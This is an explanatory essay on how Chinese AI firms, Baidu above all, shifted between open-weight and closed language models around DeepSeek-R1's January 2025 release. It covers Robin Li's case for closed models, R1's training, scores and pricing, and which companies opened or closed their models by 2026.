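# How Chinese AI companies changed their views on open and closed models after DeepSeek-R1

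## What Chinese AI companies said about open and closed models before 2025

Some Chinese AI companies release open language models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Others keep their models closed, meaning the models stay on the company's servers and customers can use them only through an app or a paid connection. In 2024 the heads of several of these companies argued in public over which approach was better. Robin Li, founder and chief executive of the search company Baidu, was the best-known defender of closed models. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, an open model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Baidu promised within weeks to open its own models, and other companies opened theirs during the year. By December 2026 some had closed their best models again.

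### What a company publishes when it opens a model

A large language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn a question into an answer. During training, a computer adjusts the weights over enormous quantities of text until the model predicts text well. A company that opens a model puts the weights online, usually with the program that runs it and a licence. People who download the weights can run the model privately and can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. They usually don't get the original training data, so they can't rebuild the model from scratch.

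A model whose weights are published is, strictly speaking, an "open-weight" model. In Chinese debate people mostly call it "open source" (开源), as did nearly everyone in the 2024 argument. A Chinese journal article of 2025, *人工智能时代的开源与闭源技术模式探讨* ("A discussion of open-source and closed-source technology models in the age of AI"), lists Llama 2 and 3, from the American company Meta, and Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, among models whose training data stayed closed. Licences also vary. Meta wrote its own for Llama, while Mistral used Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows free commercial use.

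Open models are harder to improve collectively than open-source software. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux, the free operating system, can correct the code and submit the change, which reaches every user after review. Model weights contain no lines of code to correct, and if two people fine-tune the same model, they end up with two separate models and no routine way to combine their work.

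A company can earn money from either a closed or an open-weight model. With a closed model, it can sell subscriptions to an app or charge other firms, usually per token (a fragment of a word), for access through an API, a connection that lets their software use the model. The developer of an open-weight model can sell the same services, because most customers don't own machines that can run it, but rivals can download the model and sell them too. A cloud company can give the weights away and rent out the computers that run them. Other firms charge clients for adapting a free model to their business.

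### Robin Li's case for closed models

Li set out his case in an internal speech on 11 April 2024, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 4 July, and in a question session with Baidu employees that the press reported on 11 September. His case rests on four premises, some stronger than others.

One argument Baidu's Li Yanhong made against open models was that outsiders cannot improve them as they improve Linux. *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says* (Liu, 2024) reported that in April he said users cannot see what happens in the parameters, and that Llama remains Meta's product however many people Meta invites to contribute. In July, according to Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong* (2024), he said that someone who downloads a model gets only "a bunch of parameters", still has to do the fine-tuning and safety work, and doesn't know which data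 went into the model or in what proportions.

This description is mostly right, but outsiders can still add something. Caixin's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024) describes how Xue Dong, an associate professor at East China University of Science and Technology, led a team that built MindChat, a chatbot for psychological support, on open models from several Chinese developers. Li argued that in such cases the modified copy becomes a standalone model and misses the developer's improvements to the original. That is a real drawback, though a team can get those improvements by repeating its fine-tuning on the next release.

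Li's commercial premise was that closed models earn the money that pays for computing power and talent. "Being closed source allows us to make money," he said in April, as translated in TechNode's *Open source models make little sense, says Baidu CEO* (2024). Testing this premise takes time, because it means watching whether companies that give their weights away can keep paying for better models. In 2024, Alibaba was doing so with the backing of its e-commerce and cloud business, and DeepSeek with the backing of a hedge fund. The two cases show that a company can fund training without selling a closed model, but they don't prove that open weights pay for themselves.

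Li also gave two separate arguments that closed models are cheaper and faster to run. *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech* (Liu, 2024) reports the one he made in July, that a closed model is more capable than an open model of the same size. An open model therefore needs more parameters to match it, he said, which makes its answers slower and more expensive. Outsiders can hardly check this, since companies seldom disclose the size of their closed models. Li's example was Baidu's work on generating novels, where the share of usable text rose greatly after a switch from an open model to a lightweight model and then to Baidu's Ernie 4.0. Sina Technology's account gives no figures and doesn't name the open model.

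The September argument was about idle machines. In the transcript that appears in Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024), Li said that Baidu's customers share its GPUs, the chips that run the models, and keep them more than 90% busy, while a firm that installs its own copy of an open model may have few users. The arithmetic is simple. A server costs about as much per hour idle as busy, so a private server that is busy 9% of the time costs ten times as much per answer as one that is busy 90% of the time. Li added that Ernie handled a volume of requests that no open model could claim. (The English transcript puts it at 6 billion calls a day. That is almost certainly a mistranslation of 600 million, since Li had given 500 million in July and, as Yicai's *This Round of AI, LLM Boom Is Not a Bubble* reported, gave 1.5 billion in November.)

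This is a good argument against running a private copy for a handful of employees, but a poor one against open weights, because a developer or cloud company can serve an open model to thousands of customers from shared machines, just as Baidu served Ernie. DeepSeek was already doing so in May 2024, when it released an open-weight model, V2, and sold access for 1 yuan per million tokens. According to the interview in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, that was about a seventh of the cost of Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu itself then cut their prices. These comparisons don't account for differences in quality, so V2 didn't refute Li outright. But anyone could have checked his premise about cost in 2024, and the best evidence was against it before he spoke in July.

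The last premise, that the best models are closed, was fair at the time. Li said in April that it held in both China and the United States, and one of his sharpest critics conceded much the same about GPT-4. Li went further in September, telling employees that the gap between models would grow. He dismissed rankings that showed it shrinking, arguing that developers tune their models to the tests, and preferred to judge a model by its usefulness in customers' applications. His objection to the tests was reasonable, but his own measure makes the premise harder for outsiders to check because each company holds the evidence about its own customers.

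Li granted that open models were useful for research and teaching. He also said repeatedly that a model without applications is worthless, whether open or closed. This fits poorly with the rest of his argument for closed models, because if the money is in applications, a company gives up less by publishing its model and selling the applications it builds on top.

### Replies from 360, Cheetah Mobile and Alibaba Cloud

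At a Harvard forum in April 2024, Zhou Hongyi, the head of the security company 360, called the claim that open models are inferior "nonsense". Caixin noted that many took the remark as aimed at Li. On 31 July he said that 360 "strongly supports open source" and that large models should not become the moneymakers of a few firms. But TMTPost's *Founder of 360 Group Advocates for Open Access to AI Models* explains that 360 was making its security models free to customers who bought its standard products, which is not the same as releasing their weights. Zhou defended charging by the token for general models, because every answer costs the provider money. 360 was also putting models from 15 providers, including Baidu, into a single assistant, so it stood to gain from cheap and plentiful models.

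Fu Sheng, chief executive of the software company Cheetah Mobile, made a more practical argument at the July conference in Shanghai. TMTPost's *Cheetah Mobile CEO Calls Paid Closed Large Model as "Stupid Tax"* (2024) reports that he called paid closed models a "stupid tax", saying that a firm could spend millions a year on licence and API fees and end up with a showpiece that its employees couldn't use. TMTPost's *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless* reports that Li called open models an "intellectual tax" the same month. Both phrases probably translate the same Chinese slang (智商税) for money wasted through gullibility.

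Despite the insult, Fu's position was moderate. He said that he was not wholly in the open-source camp, that closed models might be slightly better because companies had put more money and people into them, and that no open model had passed GPT-4 in overall ability. But he argued that most businesses don't need the best model. For his clients' specific tasks, an open model was good enough, cost less and raised fewer worries about data security. Fu too had a commercial interest in his argument, since Cheetah Mobile was building private, customised models for companies. Still, unlike Zhou's argument, Fu's holds even if Li was right that the best models are closed.

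Some users had reached Fu's conclusion on their own. Caixin reported that Liu Ming, a designer in Zhejiang province, judged closed models too expensive and too risky for his work. By the end of 2023 he was running Alibaba's open Qwen-72B, which he found as accurate as the closed alternatives.

Alibaba responded to Li mostly through its actions. Zhou Jingren, chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, told Caixin that the company wanted to build an open ecosystem and not keep its models proprietary. Its ModelScope site offered more than 4,000 models to 4.4 million developers. Alibaba also wanted to promote its cloud services. Free weights help because developers who adopt Qwen need computers to run it on, and Alibaba rents them out. Cao reported in *Alibaba strengthens commitment to open-source development of AI models* that the company meant to become "more aggressive" in open source. Baidu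 also had a cloud business, and according to Caixin its development platform carried open models alongside Ernie. So the two companies' products differed less than their views on which of them customers would pay for.

### Liang Wenfeng and Yang Zhilin on what a lead is worth

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, rarely spoke in public, but he explained his reasons for openness in a July 2024 interview with a publication of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, which ChinaTalk later translated. The interviewer asked how DeepSeek could protect itself if it published its inventions, such as the method that let its V2 model run on far less memory. Liang answered that secrecy protects a disruptive technology only temporarily, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up by keeping its work secret. He thought rivals could not quickly copy a team that has learned how to innovate. He said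 that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing, and that publishing helps it attract and keep such a team because researchers like to see others follow their work. He said "We will not change to closed source" when asked whether DeepSeek would later close its models, as OpenAI and Mistral had done.

Li and Liang both thought that technical leads don't last long. Li told his employees in September that staying even six months ahead of competitors could mean 70% of the market, so he considered a short lead well worth protecting if the company kept renewing it. Liang also thought that copying takes time and money, but he relied on his team to produce the next advance and saw little to gain from keeping the last one secret.

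Li and Liang also disagreed about what attracts talent. Li thought it was money. Liang said it was hard problems, and that openness also earns respect. He described the V2 team as mostly recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities, with nobody who had returned from abroad. This shows that DeepSeek could hire well, but not how much of its appeal came from openness rather than its freedom to do research.

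DeepSeek could also keep its models open more easily than most companies. High-Flyer, the hedge fund Liang had run before, funded the company, and he had no plans to raise money from investors. Nor did he regard cloud services as a main goal. He said that export bans had left him short of advanced chips, but that he wasn't short of money. V2 earned a small margin over its costs, but a start-up that had to show investors growing revenue could not have treated openness as free.

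Yang Zhilin ran such a start-up, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot. In February 2024 he was already making much the same argument that Li would make in April. In the interview in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, he mentioned only briefly that Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, had users too scattered to help it improve, while the closed service Midjourney had grown explosively by learning from its users. Later that month he told Tencent News that open models were behind closed ones and that he saw no sign that this was temporary. He said open models no longer drew on everyone's work as open-source software had, because one company still did the development and many outside contributions had not been tested with serious computing power. He expected closed companies to attract the talent and the capital.

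Unlike Li, Yang also said that a company with a leading model would probably be unreasonable to publish it. A company that was behind might well do so, he said, since its model was worth little anyway and a free release could disrupt the market for others. If he was right, companies would open their models while they were catching up and close them once they led. That fits 2024 reasonably well, when Alibaba and DeepSeek both trailed OpenAI, but it doesn't fit Liang's promise, which had no exception for success. Moonshot kept its own weights private at the time and offered Kimi as a consumer product, and began to publish its models only later.

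### Who had already published weights

Closed models were never the norm in China before R1. In a June 2024 overview of the debate, Caixin placed Alibaba, the start-ups 01.AI and ModelBest, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, on the open side. In mid-2023, a year and a half before R1, Xue's team could choose among open models from Alibaba, the start-up Baichuan, and a group that included SenseTime and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* also notes that Alibaba had been developing Qwen long before DeepSeek became famous.

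These companies differed in how open they were. Alibaba had published many of its models, and DeepSeek had committed to publishing all of its own. Baidu was the main exception to this openness among the large companies. ABI Research's *Chinese Hyperscalers and Model Developers Expand Open-Source AI Contributions* describes Baidu as "very vocal" about its closed approach while Alibaba and others were expanding their open releases.

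## How DeepSeek-R1 changed Baidu's position in 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek put R1's weights online under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, change and sell them. In its release notice DeepSeek (2025) claimed performance "on par with OpenAI-o1", a reasoning model that OpenAI offered only as a closed service. The same day it released six smaller models and a technical report on R1's training, but not the training data. It also allowed customers to train their own models on R1's answers.

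### R1's training, scores and price

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the method in enough detail for other laboratories to try it. They started from the base version of V3, DeepSeek's general model of December 2024, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. Each answer earned a reward r for being correct and for setting out its reasoning in the required format, and the training program then compared it with the rest of its group:

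A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training made answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0, each right answer has an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody had to write example solutions. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

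The resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote answers that were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1, the team added a few thousand readable examples at the start of training, then about 800,000 selected examples that included writing and factual questions, and then a second round of training by reward.

Guo and colleagues report these scores for the finished model and for o1:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
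|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

So "on par" was fair for mathematics and competitive programming but generous for factual knowledge. The o1 scores come from OpenAI's reports, because DeepSeek had trouble reaching o1's API from mainland China. Some outside evidence came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. On 24 January, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in the site's ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

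The price difference between DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 was much larger than any difference in quality. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. Kowatek's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* lists o1's prices as $15 and $60, about 27 times as much.

The training cost of about $5.6 million often quoted for R1 is for V3, its base model. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of GPU time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Guo and colleagues later reported that R1 took a further 147,000 hours, or $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this is on top of the base model's cost, so the two together cost roughly $5.9 million. Some people suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs, but the research group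 Epoch AI found that implausible. Even if accurate, the $5.9 million covers only the notional rent for the training itself, not salaries or earlier experiments, so it doesn't show what it costs to run a company like DeepSeek.

### The app and the rivals that adopted R1

Most people met DeepSeek through its free chatbot app, which came out on 10 January and ran on V3, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025). DeepSeek's chat service offered R1 as an option called DeepThink. The app reached the top of the American App Store on Sunday 26 January, up from 31st place a couple of days earlier, according to Economy Middle East. Global Times' *Chinese AI app DeepSeek tops Apple App Store's free downloads* (2025) reported that on Monday it led the free charts in both China and the United States. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia were down more than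 13% by late that morning, according to OPB's *US stock markets tumble as investors worry about DeepSeek* (2025).

DeepSeek's app had 16 million downloads in its first 18 days and more than 30 million daily users on 1 February, according to a report on the website of China's Ministry of Commerce. Later that month, Yicai Global's *DeepSeek's daily active users surpassed Doubao* cited data from the research firm QuestMobile that put DeepSeek ahead of ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao. QuestMobile (2025) put DeepSeek above 180 million users in the month after its launch, with Doubao just over 100 million. Li Chao (2025) of iResearch, another research firm, counted devices in *2025年中国AI类App流量分析报告* ("Traffic analysis of Chinese AI apps, 2025") and found 18.9 million for DeepSeek in January and over 100 million in March, against 74 million for Doubao. The size of DeepSeek's audience is uncertain, but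 both firms found that it had overtaken the app of a far larger company within about two months.

The success of DeepSeek's app is weak evidence for the value of open weights. The app was free and its users didn't download the weights, so DeepSeek could have offered them the same chatbot with a closed model. Openness mattered more to other companies. China Daily reported that heavy traffic had overloaded DeepSeek's servers, and that other companies were building services on its models in response. The cloud businesses of Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu all offered DeepSeek's models.

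Tencent went further, adding R1 by mid-February to its coding assistant and its chatbot Yuanbao, where users could choose between R1 and Tencent's own Hunyuan model. On 16 February it confirmed that it was testing R1 in the search function of WeChat, the messaging app most of China uses. The Taiwanese financial site cnyes noted that this involved no partnership with DeepSeek. The question-and-answer site Zhihu had added R1 on 11 February. Fortune (2025) reported that the carmakers BYD and Geely were putting DeepSeek's software into their cars.

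DeepSeek didn't necessarily profit when other companies used its models, because a company can run the weights on its own machines without paying DeepSeek, and it keeps the users. QuestMobile found that Yuanbao and Nano AI Search, an app from 360, rose into the top five Chinese AI apps with the help of DeepSeek's models.

### Baidu from February to November 2025

Li first responded publicly at the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 11 February, where he defended spending. He said that "innovation can't be planned" and that a company can only create conditions for it. He welcomed the falling cost of running models. But he insisted that companies had to keep investing while the technology was changing so fast (Lim, 2025, *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up*).

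Two days later, Baidu made its first concession by announcing that Ernie Bot would be free from 1 April, ending a membership that had cost 49.9 yuan a month since November 2023 (Caixin Global, *DeepSeek's Meteoric Rise Forces Baidu to Drop Chatbot Paywalls*, 2025). The same week, it promised to open its next model, Ernie 4.5, from 30 June.

On 16 February, the day of Tencent's announcement, Baidu said that it would add DeepSeek's models to its search engine alongside Ernie. TechNode (2025) reported that they would be free for search users, and that developers could also use DeepSeek's model in AgentBuilder, Baidu's platform for building software assistants. Baidu's shares fell nearly 7% the next day. The Hong Kong news agency ET Net (經濟通) reported that investors saw the use of a rival's model in Baidu's best product as a sign that Baidu had fallen behind. That may not be the whole explanation.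 Dao Insights reported that some commentators blamed the fall on Li's absence from footage of a meeting that day between President Xi Jinping and leading entrepreneurs.

On Baidu's *BIDU Q4 2024 Earnings Call* on 18 February, an analyst asked Li about the decision to open Ernie. Li said Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that "open sourcing the best models can greatly help adoption", because people try an open model out of curiosity. He said a free chatbot would also let people compare Ernie with other models on equal terms. He added that the decision reflected confidence in Baidu's technological lead. That claim is hard to accept, because by his own account Ernie's last major upgrade was in October 2023, and Master (2025), in *China's Baidu launches two new AI models as industry competition heats up*, wrote that Baidu had struggled to get Ernie widely adopted.

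Baidu launched Ernie 4.5 on 16 March together with X1, a reasoning model and its most direct answer to R1. Fortune (2025) reported that Baidu made both free to chatbot users immediately, about two weeks ahead of schedule. In April Li criticized DeepSeek's model for handling only text. Forrester's *Baidu Founder Highlights 'Shrinking' Demand For DeepSeek's Text-Based AI* takes its title from a Financial Times report on his remarks. His criticism was not an argument for closed weights, and by then he had committed to publishing Baidu's own.

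On 30 June, as promised, Baidu released ten variants of Ernie 4.5 under Apache 2.0. The release did not include X1. It came three and a half months after Ernie 4.5's launch, whereas DeepSeek had published R1's weights on the day it launched the model. In November, Baidu presented its next flagship, Ernie 5.0, as a closed model.

### Li's 2024 premises after R1

Of Li's claims, R1 most weakened the one that the best models are closed, though o1 still led on factual questions and graduate-level science. Li had told employees in September 2024 that the gap between models would grow, but four months later an open-weight model matched one of OpenAI's best in mathematics. He had also told them that usefulness in real applications was a better measure than test scores. R1 did even better by that measure, because Tencent and Baidu put it into their main products even though both had their own models.

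R1 also weakened his claims about cost. He had expected open models to need more parameters than closed ones. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so each answer takes much less computing than its total size suggests. OpenAI hasn't disclosed o1's size, and prices don't show which model costs more to run, since a company can sell below cost or take a large margin. Still, o1's price was 27 times R1's, which leaves little support for the idea that open models are inherently more expensive.

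Baidu's cloud platform began to sell access to DeepSeek's V3 and R1 alongside Ernie. It ran the models on machines that many customers share, which addressed Robin Li's argument about idle private servers. On the February call, an executive promised "highly competitive" prices for every model the platform hosted.

The premise that outsiders can't improve an open model the way they improve Linux held up better, since DeepSeek developed R1 without public contributions. But the release showed another way for outsiders to build on open weights. DeepSeek made its six smaller models by fine-tuning four versions of Alibaba's Qwen and two of Meta's Llama on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. Guo and colleagues report that these models reasoned better than the originals. They are separate models, as Li would have predicted, but Alibaba and Meta could read the method and use it in their next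 releases, which is arguably more useful to them than a corrected copy of their own model.

R1 did not test the premise about revenue, on which Li's case for closed models most depends. DeepSeek still had its hedge fund's money and gave its chatbot away, so its popularity doesn't show whether an open-weight developer can support itself. If anything, Tencent and 360 gained users so easily with DeepSeek's models that Li's worry has some support. The low training cost doesn't settle the matter either, because it is based on an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, and someone first had to pay for the cluster of 2,048 advanced chips on which DeepSeek trained V3.

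Baidu was also a poor test of whether a company can profit from open models. Advertising brought in 65% of its core revenue in the last quarter of 2024, so it could afford to open a model without expecting to earn money from it directly. Its cloud revenue grew 26% that quarter, and an executive said that customers who started by paying for model access tended to spend more on its cloud services later. That gives Baidu a plausible way to profit from open weights, much like Alibaba's. But Ernie was still closed during that growth, so advocates of either approach could cite it as evidence. A fair test would need a company that earns most of its revenue from its models, releases the best of them openly, and publishes its accounts for several years.

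### Whether Li changed his mind

In February, Li announced the open weights and the free chatbot as two parts of one decision, and he defended both by saying that more people would try Ernie. He did not say that open models are cheaper to run or that outsiders would improve Ernie, and he didn't withdraw his claim that closed models make money. He also repeated his view from 2024 that a model becomes valuable only when it solves real problems at scale, "no matter open source or close source".

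Baidu's change may have gone deeper than a bid for attention. In 2024 Li said open models were useful for teaching and research, but he treated keeping Ernie closed as the obvious choice for a business. By June 2025 he had published a commercial model under a licence that lets competitors sell it. A company that only wanted attention could have opened a small or outdated model, or set restrictive terms. TMTPost's *Baidu CEO Credits DeepSeek for Pushing Company to Open-Source Its AI Model* (2025) called the decision a significant shift, which is accurate as a description of Baidu's actions.

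Baidu kept its next flagship, Ernie 5.0, closed, which suggests that Li had not come to see opening the best models as good business in general. He may have changed his mind and then changed it back after seeing what the release of Ernie 4.5 achieved, but checking this would require figures on how many customers the open weights brought to Baidu's cloud. The simpler explanation, and the more likely one on the public record, is that Li still thought closed models make money, but in early 2025 Baidu needed users more than it needed Ernie's fees.

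## Which other companies opened their models in 2025, and who said open source had won

Of six other important companies in 2025, only Moonshot, like Baidu, switched from closed models to open ones. Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and Tencent had published weights before R1 and published more afterward. ByteDance, whose chatbot Doubao is the most popular in China, released some smaller work but kept its main models closed.

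### Moonshot's change of course

In 2024 Yang Zhilin had expected trailing companies, not leaders, to publish their models. In 2025 his company, Moonshot, was trailing. Monthly users of its Kimi chatbot fell from 36 million in November 2024 to 9.67 million in September 2025, according to Caixin's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025). In The Wire China's *Who Is Moonshot AI* (2025), the newsletter writer Tony Peng says the company lost momentum after DeepSeek's success in January and regained it with a new model, K2.

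Moonshot started with small models. Moonlight, the first notable one that Stanford HAI lists, came out on 22 February 2025, a month after R1. A month is very little time to train even a small model, so Moonshot had probably begun work on it before R1, though it could have decided to publish it before or after R1 came out.

K2, released on 11 July, was the flagship. It has a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token, and is strongest at coding and at agent work, in which a model uses software tools to complete a task in many steps. Its licence is the MIT licence with an added condition that a company must credit the model if its product has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. The condition doesn't require payment, though some people think it goes against the spirit of open source.

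Chen wrote in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market* that Moonshot wanted fresh attention and an edge over rivals such as DeepSeek. Yang had predicted something similar for a company that was trailing. K2 won attention, mostly among developers. Two months after K2's release, the Kimi app still had only about a quarter of its peak audience.

Yang gave a more ambitious reason on 25 March 2026, in a speech at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing called "Open-source AI: accelerating the exploration of the limits of intelligence". He said that Moonshot publishes its new architecture and training tools so that developers everywhere can explore faster. The Huanqiu reporter Li (2026) summarizes his argument in *杨植麟:以底层创新重塑全球AI技术标准,输出智能时代中国方案* ("Yang Zhilin: reshaping global AI standards through fundamental innovation"). Yang said that building a large model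 means turning energy into intelligence, so progress depends on efficiency, and that the field still relies on components about ten years old. One of his proposed replacements lets each layer of a model draw on the outputs of all earlier layers, with about 2% overhead.

GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026) also reports Yang's claim in the speech that open models such as Kimi K2.5 are becoming a new standard, and that hardware makers often need to prove their improvements by testing on them. Such testing is weak evidence of demand, because a chipmaker can't load a closed model onto its own chips and would test on open models even if every customer preferred closed ones. Cursor, an American company that makes AI coding software, provided better evidence when it acknowledged building its latest flagship model on K2.5. Yang was promoting his own product, but in 2024 he had seen no sign that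 open models would stop trailing closed ones, and he was now telling a national forum that they were becoming a new standard.

### Companies that were already open

Alibaba released Qwen3 on 29 April 2025 under Apache 2.0, in sizes from 0.6 billion parameters to the 235-billion-parameter flagship. Alibaba had restricted the use of some models in the previous generation, including the largest, so the main change in 2025 was the licence. In September it launched a bigger model, Qwen3-Max, without releasing its weights.

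Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in March that open models put AI in the hands of everyone from small entrepreneurs to large corporations. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, said in a talk on 10 January 2026 that Qwen had been open since August 2023 and that much of this came about by chance (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). A junior colleague had suggested publishing a 1.8-billion-parameter model that the team used for internal tests, so that students without much computing power could run their experiments and graduate on time. Phone makers then asked for a slightly larger one. Lin also said that much of the team's business is closely tied to Alibaba Cloud's customers, which fits the commercial motive Alibaba already had in 2024.

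Lin also gave an example of outsiders helping. Users of an image-editing model noticed that when it removed a person from a picture, the rest shifted slightly, and the team worked on this for a later version. This only partly answers Robin Li's objection about Linux, since Alibaba had to fix the fault itself, and customers of a closed service could also have reported it.

Zhipu, a start-up from Tsinghua University now called Z.ai, had released GLM-4 in June 2024. In March 2025 it said that 2025 would be "the year of open source", and on 28 July it released its flagship, GLM-4.5, under the MIT licence. Tang Jie, its founder and chief scientist, said that Zhipu opened the model for everyone to use, and that it was ahead of Qwen and Kimi that day, though the three kept overtaking one another. Users soon found that GLM-4.5 couldn't produce a working copy of the game *Plants vs. Zombies* from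 a single request, so Zhipu trained its models in many real programming environments.

MiniMax published the weights of its MiniMax-01 models in mid-January 2025, a few days before R1, so R1 can't have prompted that decision. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) still groups MiniMax with Moonshot and Zhipu as start-ups that "adjusted rapidly" in the months after R1. MiniMax's best-known open model of the year was M2, released in October. According to Caixin, it was popular with developers overseas for its speed and cost.

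Tencent, which had put R1 into its products in February, reportedly released five open models for making 3D images in March. From May it published more models for vision, video and 3D, all areas where it was already strong. These releases were cautious, because Tencent's chatbot didn't depend on any of the models.

### Why ByteDance could stay closed

Many observers thought in early 2025 that Chinese companies now had to open their models. In a CNBC story that Newsio republished as *China's open-source embrace upends conventional wisdom around artificial intelligence*, the analyst Ray Wang said that nobody else in China could charge for what DeepSeek gave away, so competitors had to move to open-source business models.

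ByteDance kept the models behind Doubao closed, though it opened some others. It published UI-TARS-1.5, which interprets what is on a computer screen, and a coding model called Seed-Coder, along with a set of test questions, SuperGPQA. By Hugging Face's count, its releases rose eight- or ninefold in a year, about as fast as Tencent's. Hugging Face describes ByteDance as competing through its products and the enormous scale of their use. The likely reason it kept its main models closed is that open weights are a way to get noticed, and ByteDance could already reach hundreds of millions of people through Douyin, its video app. This also fits Yang's rule from 2024, if being ahead means having the most users.

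### The verdicts of 2025

Kai-Fu Lee, the investor who founded 01.AI, gave the best-known verdict in March 2025: "The biggest revelation from DeepSeek is that open-source has won." He also thought OpenAI would struggle to justify its prices against a competitor that was "free and formidable". Lee had a commercial interest in open source's success, because 01.AI had stopped training its own foundation models in mid-2024 and by March 2025 was selling companies a platform for using DeepSeek's models.

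By December Lee was claiming less. In his Financial Times column *China's open-source AI is a national advantage*, Lee (2025) wrote that open models had become the norm in China and that engineers there improve faster because they study each other's work. But he accepted that American companies still led in research, had better access to chips, and had corporate customers whose high fees paid for the next model. He compared the American companies to Apple's iOS, which is closed and very profitable, and the Chinese ones to Android, which runs more than 70% of the world's smartphones.

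Android is a less encouraging precedent than Lee suggested. Google can give it away because it earns money from the searches and app sales that Android brings. Alibaba has a similar source of income in its cloud business, but Moonshot and Zhipu would have to build one while paying for training.

Two essays in the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences* reached different conclusions in March 2025. Wu (2025), in *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development*, argued that openness is still more competitive than a closed monopoly. Wu relied on Metcalfe's law, which holds that the value of a network grows with the square of its number of users:

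V ∝ n²

On this view, ten times as many users make an open model a hundred times as valuable, because some of them test it, report faults and build tools for it. The law fits open weights less well than telephones. Every new telephone subscriber is someone else to call, but a company that runs a private copy of R1 doesn't help other companies unless it shares its work.

Wu's point about hardware is stronger. Chipmakers other than Nvidia couldn't adapt OpenAI's models to their chips, but Huawei, Cambricon and others quickly adapted DeepSeek's. Wu called DeepSeek's models a de facto standard a year before Yang said much the same of Kimi. Wu also warned that Chinese open models depend on American software and on GitHub, an American site. Wu chairs the open-source security committee of the OpenAtom Foundation, which promotes open source in China.

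The other essay, *Discussion on open-source and closed-source technology models* (Zheng and Li, 2025), declared no winner. It suggests that, besides cloud services, developers can sell support for an open model, as Red Hat does for Linux, but warns that publishing a model can reduce its commercial value. It argues that closed developers can control their data and fit their models closely to their own hardware. But it also argues that they tend to innovate more slowly once they feel secure, and that open competitors then force them to release some of their technology. That is a fair description of Baidu in early 2025.

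Later claims were more confident. In November Ni Guangnan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told an OpenAtom conference that China was "the world's largest provider of open-source large models", according to ARY News' *China surpasses US in open-source AI market, MIT study reveals*. He cited an American report that about 80% of American AI start-ups use Chinese open models, though that figure doesn't show how much each start-up uses them.

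On the first anniversary of R1, Hugging Face wrote in *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) that leading Chinese companies had come to treat open source as a long-term strategy. It credited R1 with this change because R1 made reasoning methods available to everyone, its licence made them easy to use commercially, and its success persuaded Chinese companies that they could compete. The review calls the Chinese industry before R1 "largely centered on closed models", which may be true of what businesses used but not of what most large developers published. Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open models, so it gains when companies publish more of them.

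### Doubts at a Beijing summit

Some of the people who built the open models were less impressed. At the summit on 10 January 2026 where Lin spoke, Tang said the gap between Chinese and American models "might still be widening". He said people were excited about the latest open releases, but American companies keep most of their models closed. He seems to have meant that comparing only open models makes Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are. His doubts are more credible because Zhipu had just gone public, which gave him a reason to sound optimistic.

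On 4 December 2025, the leading models from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Baidu shared first place on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, with the best American closed models, though the American models scored very slightly higher. Stanford HAI warns that developers can game such rankings.

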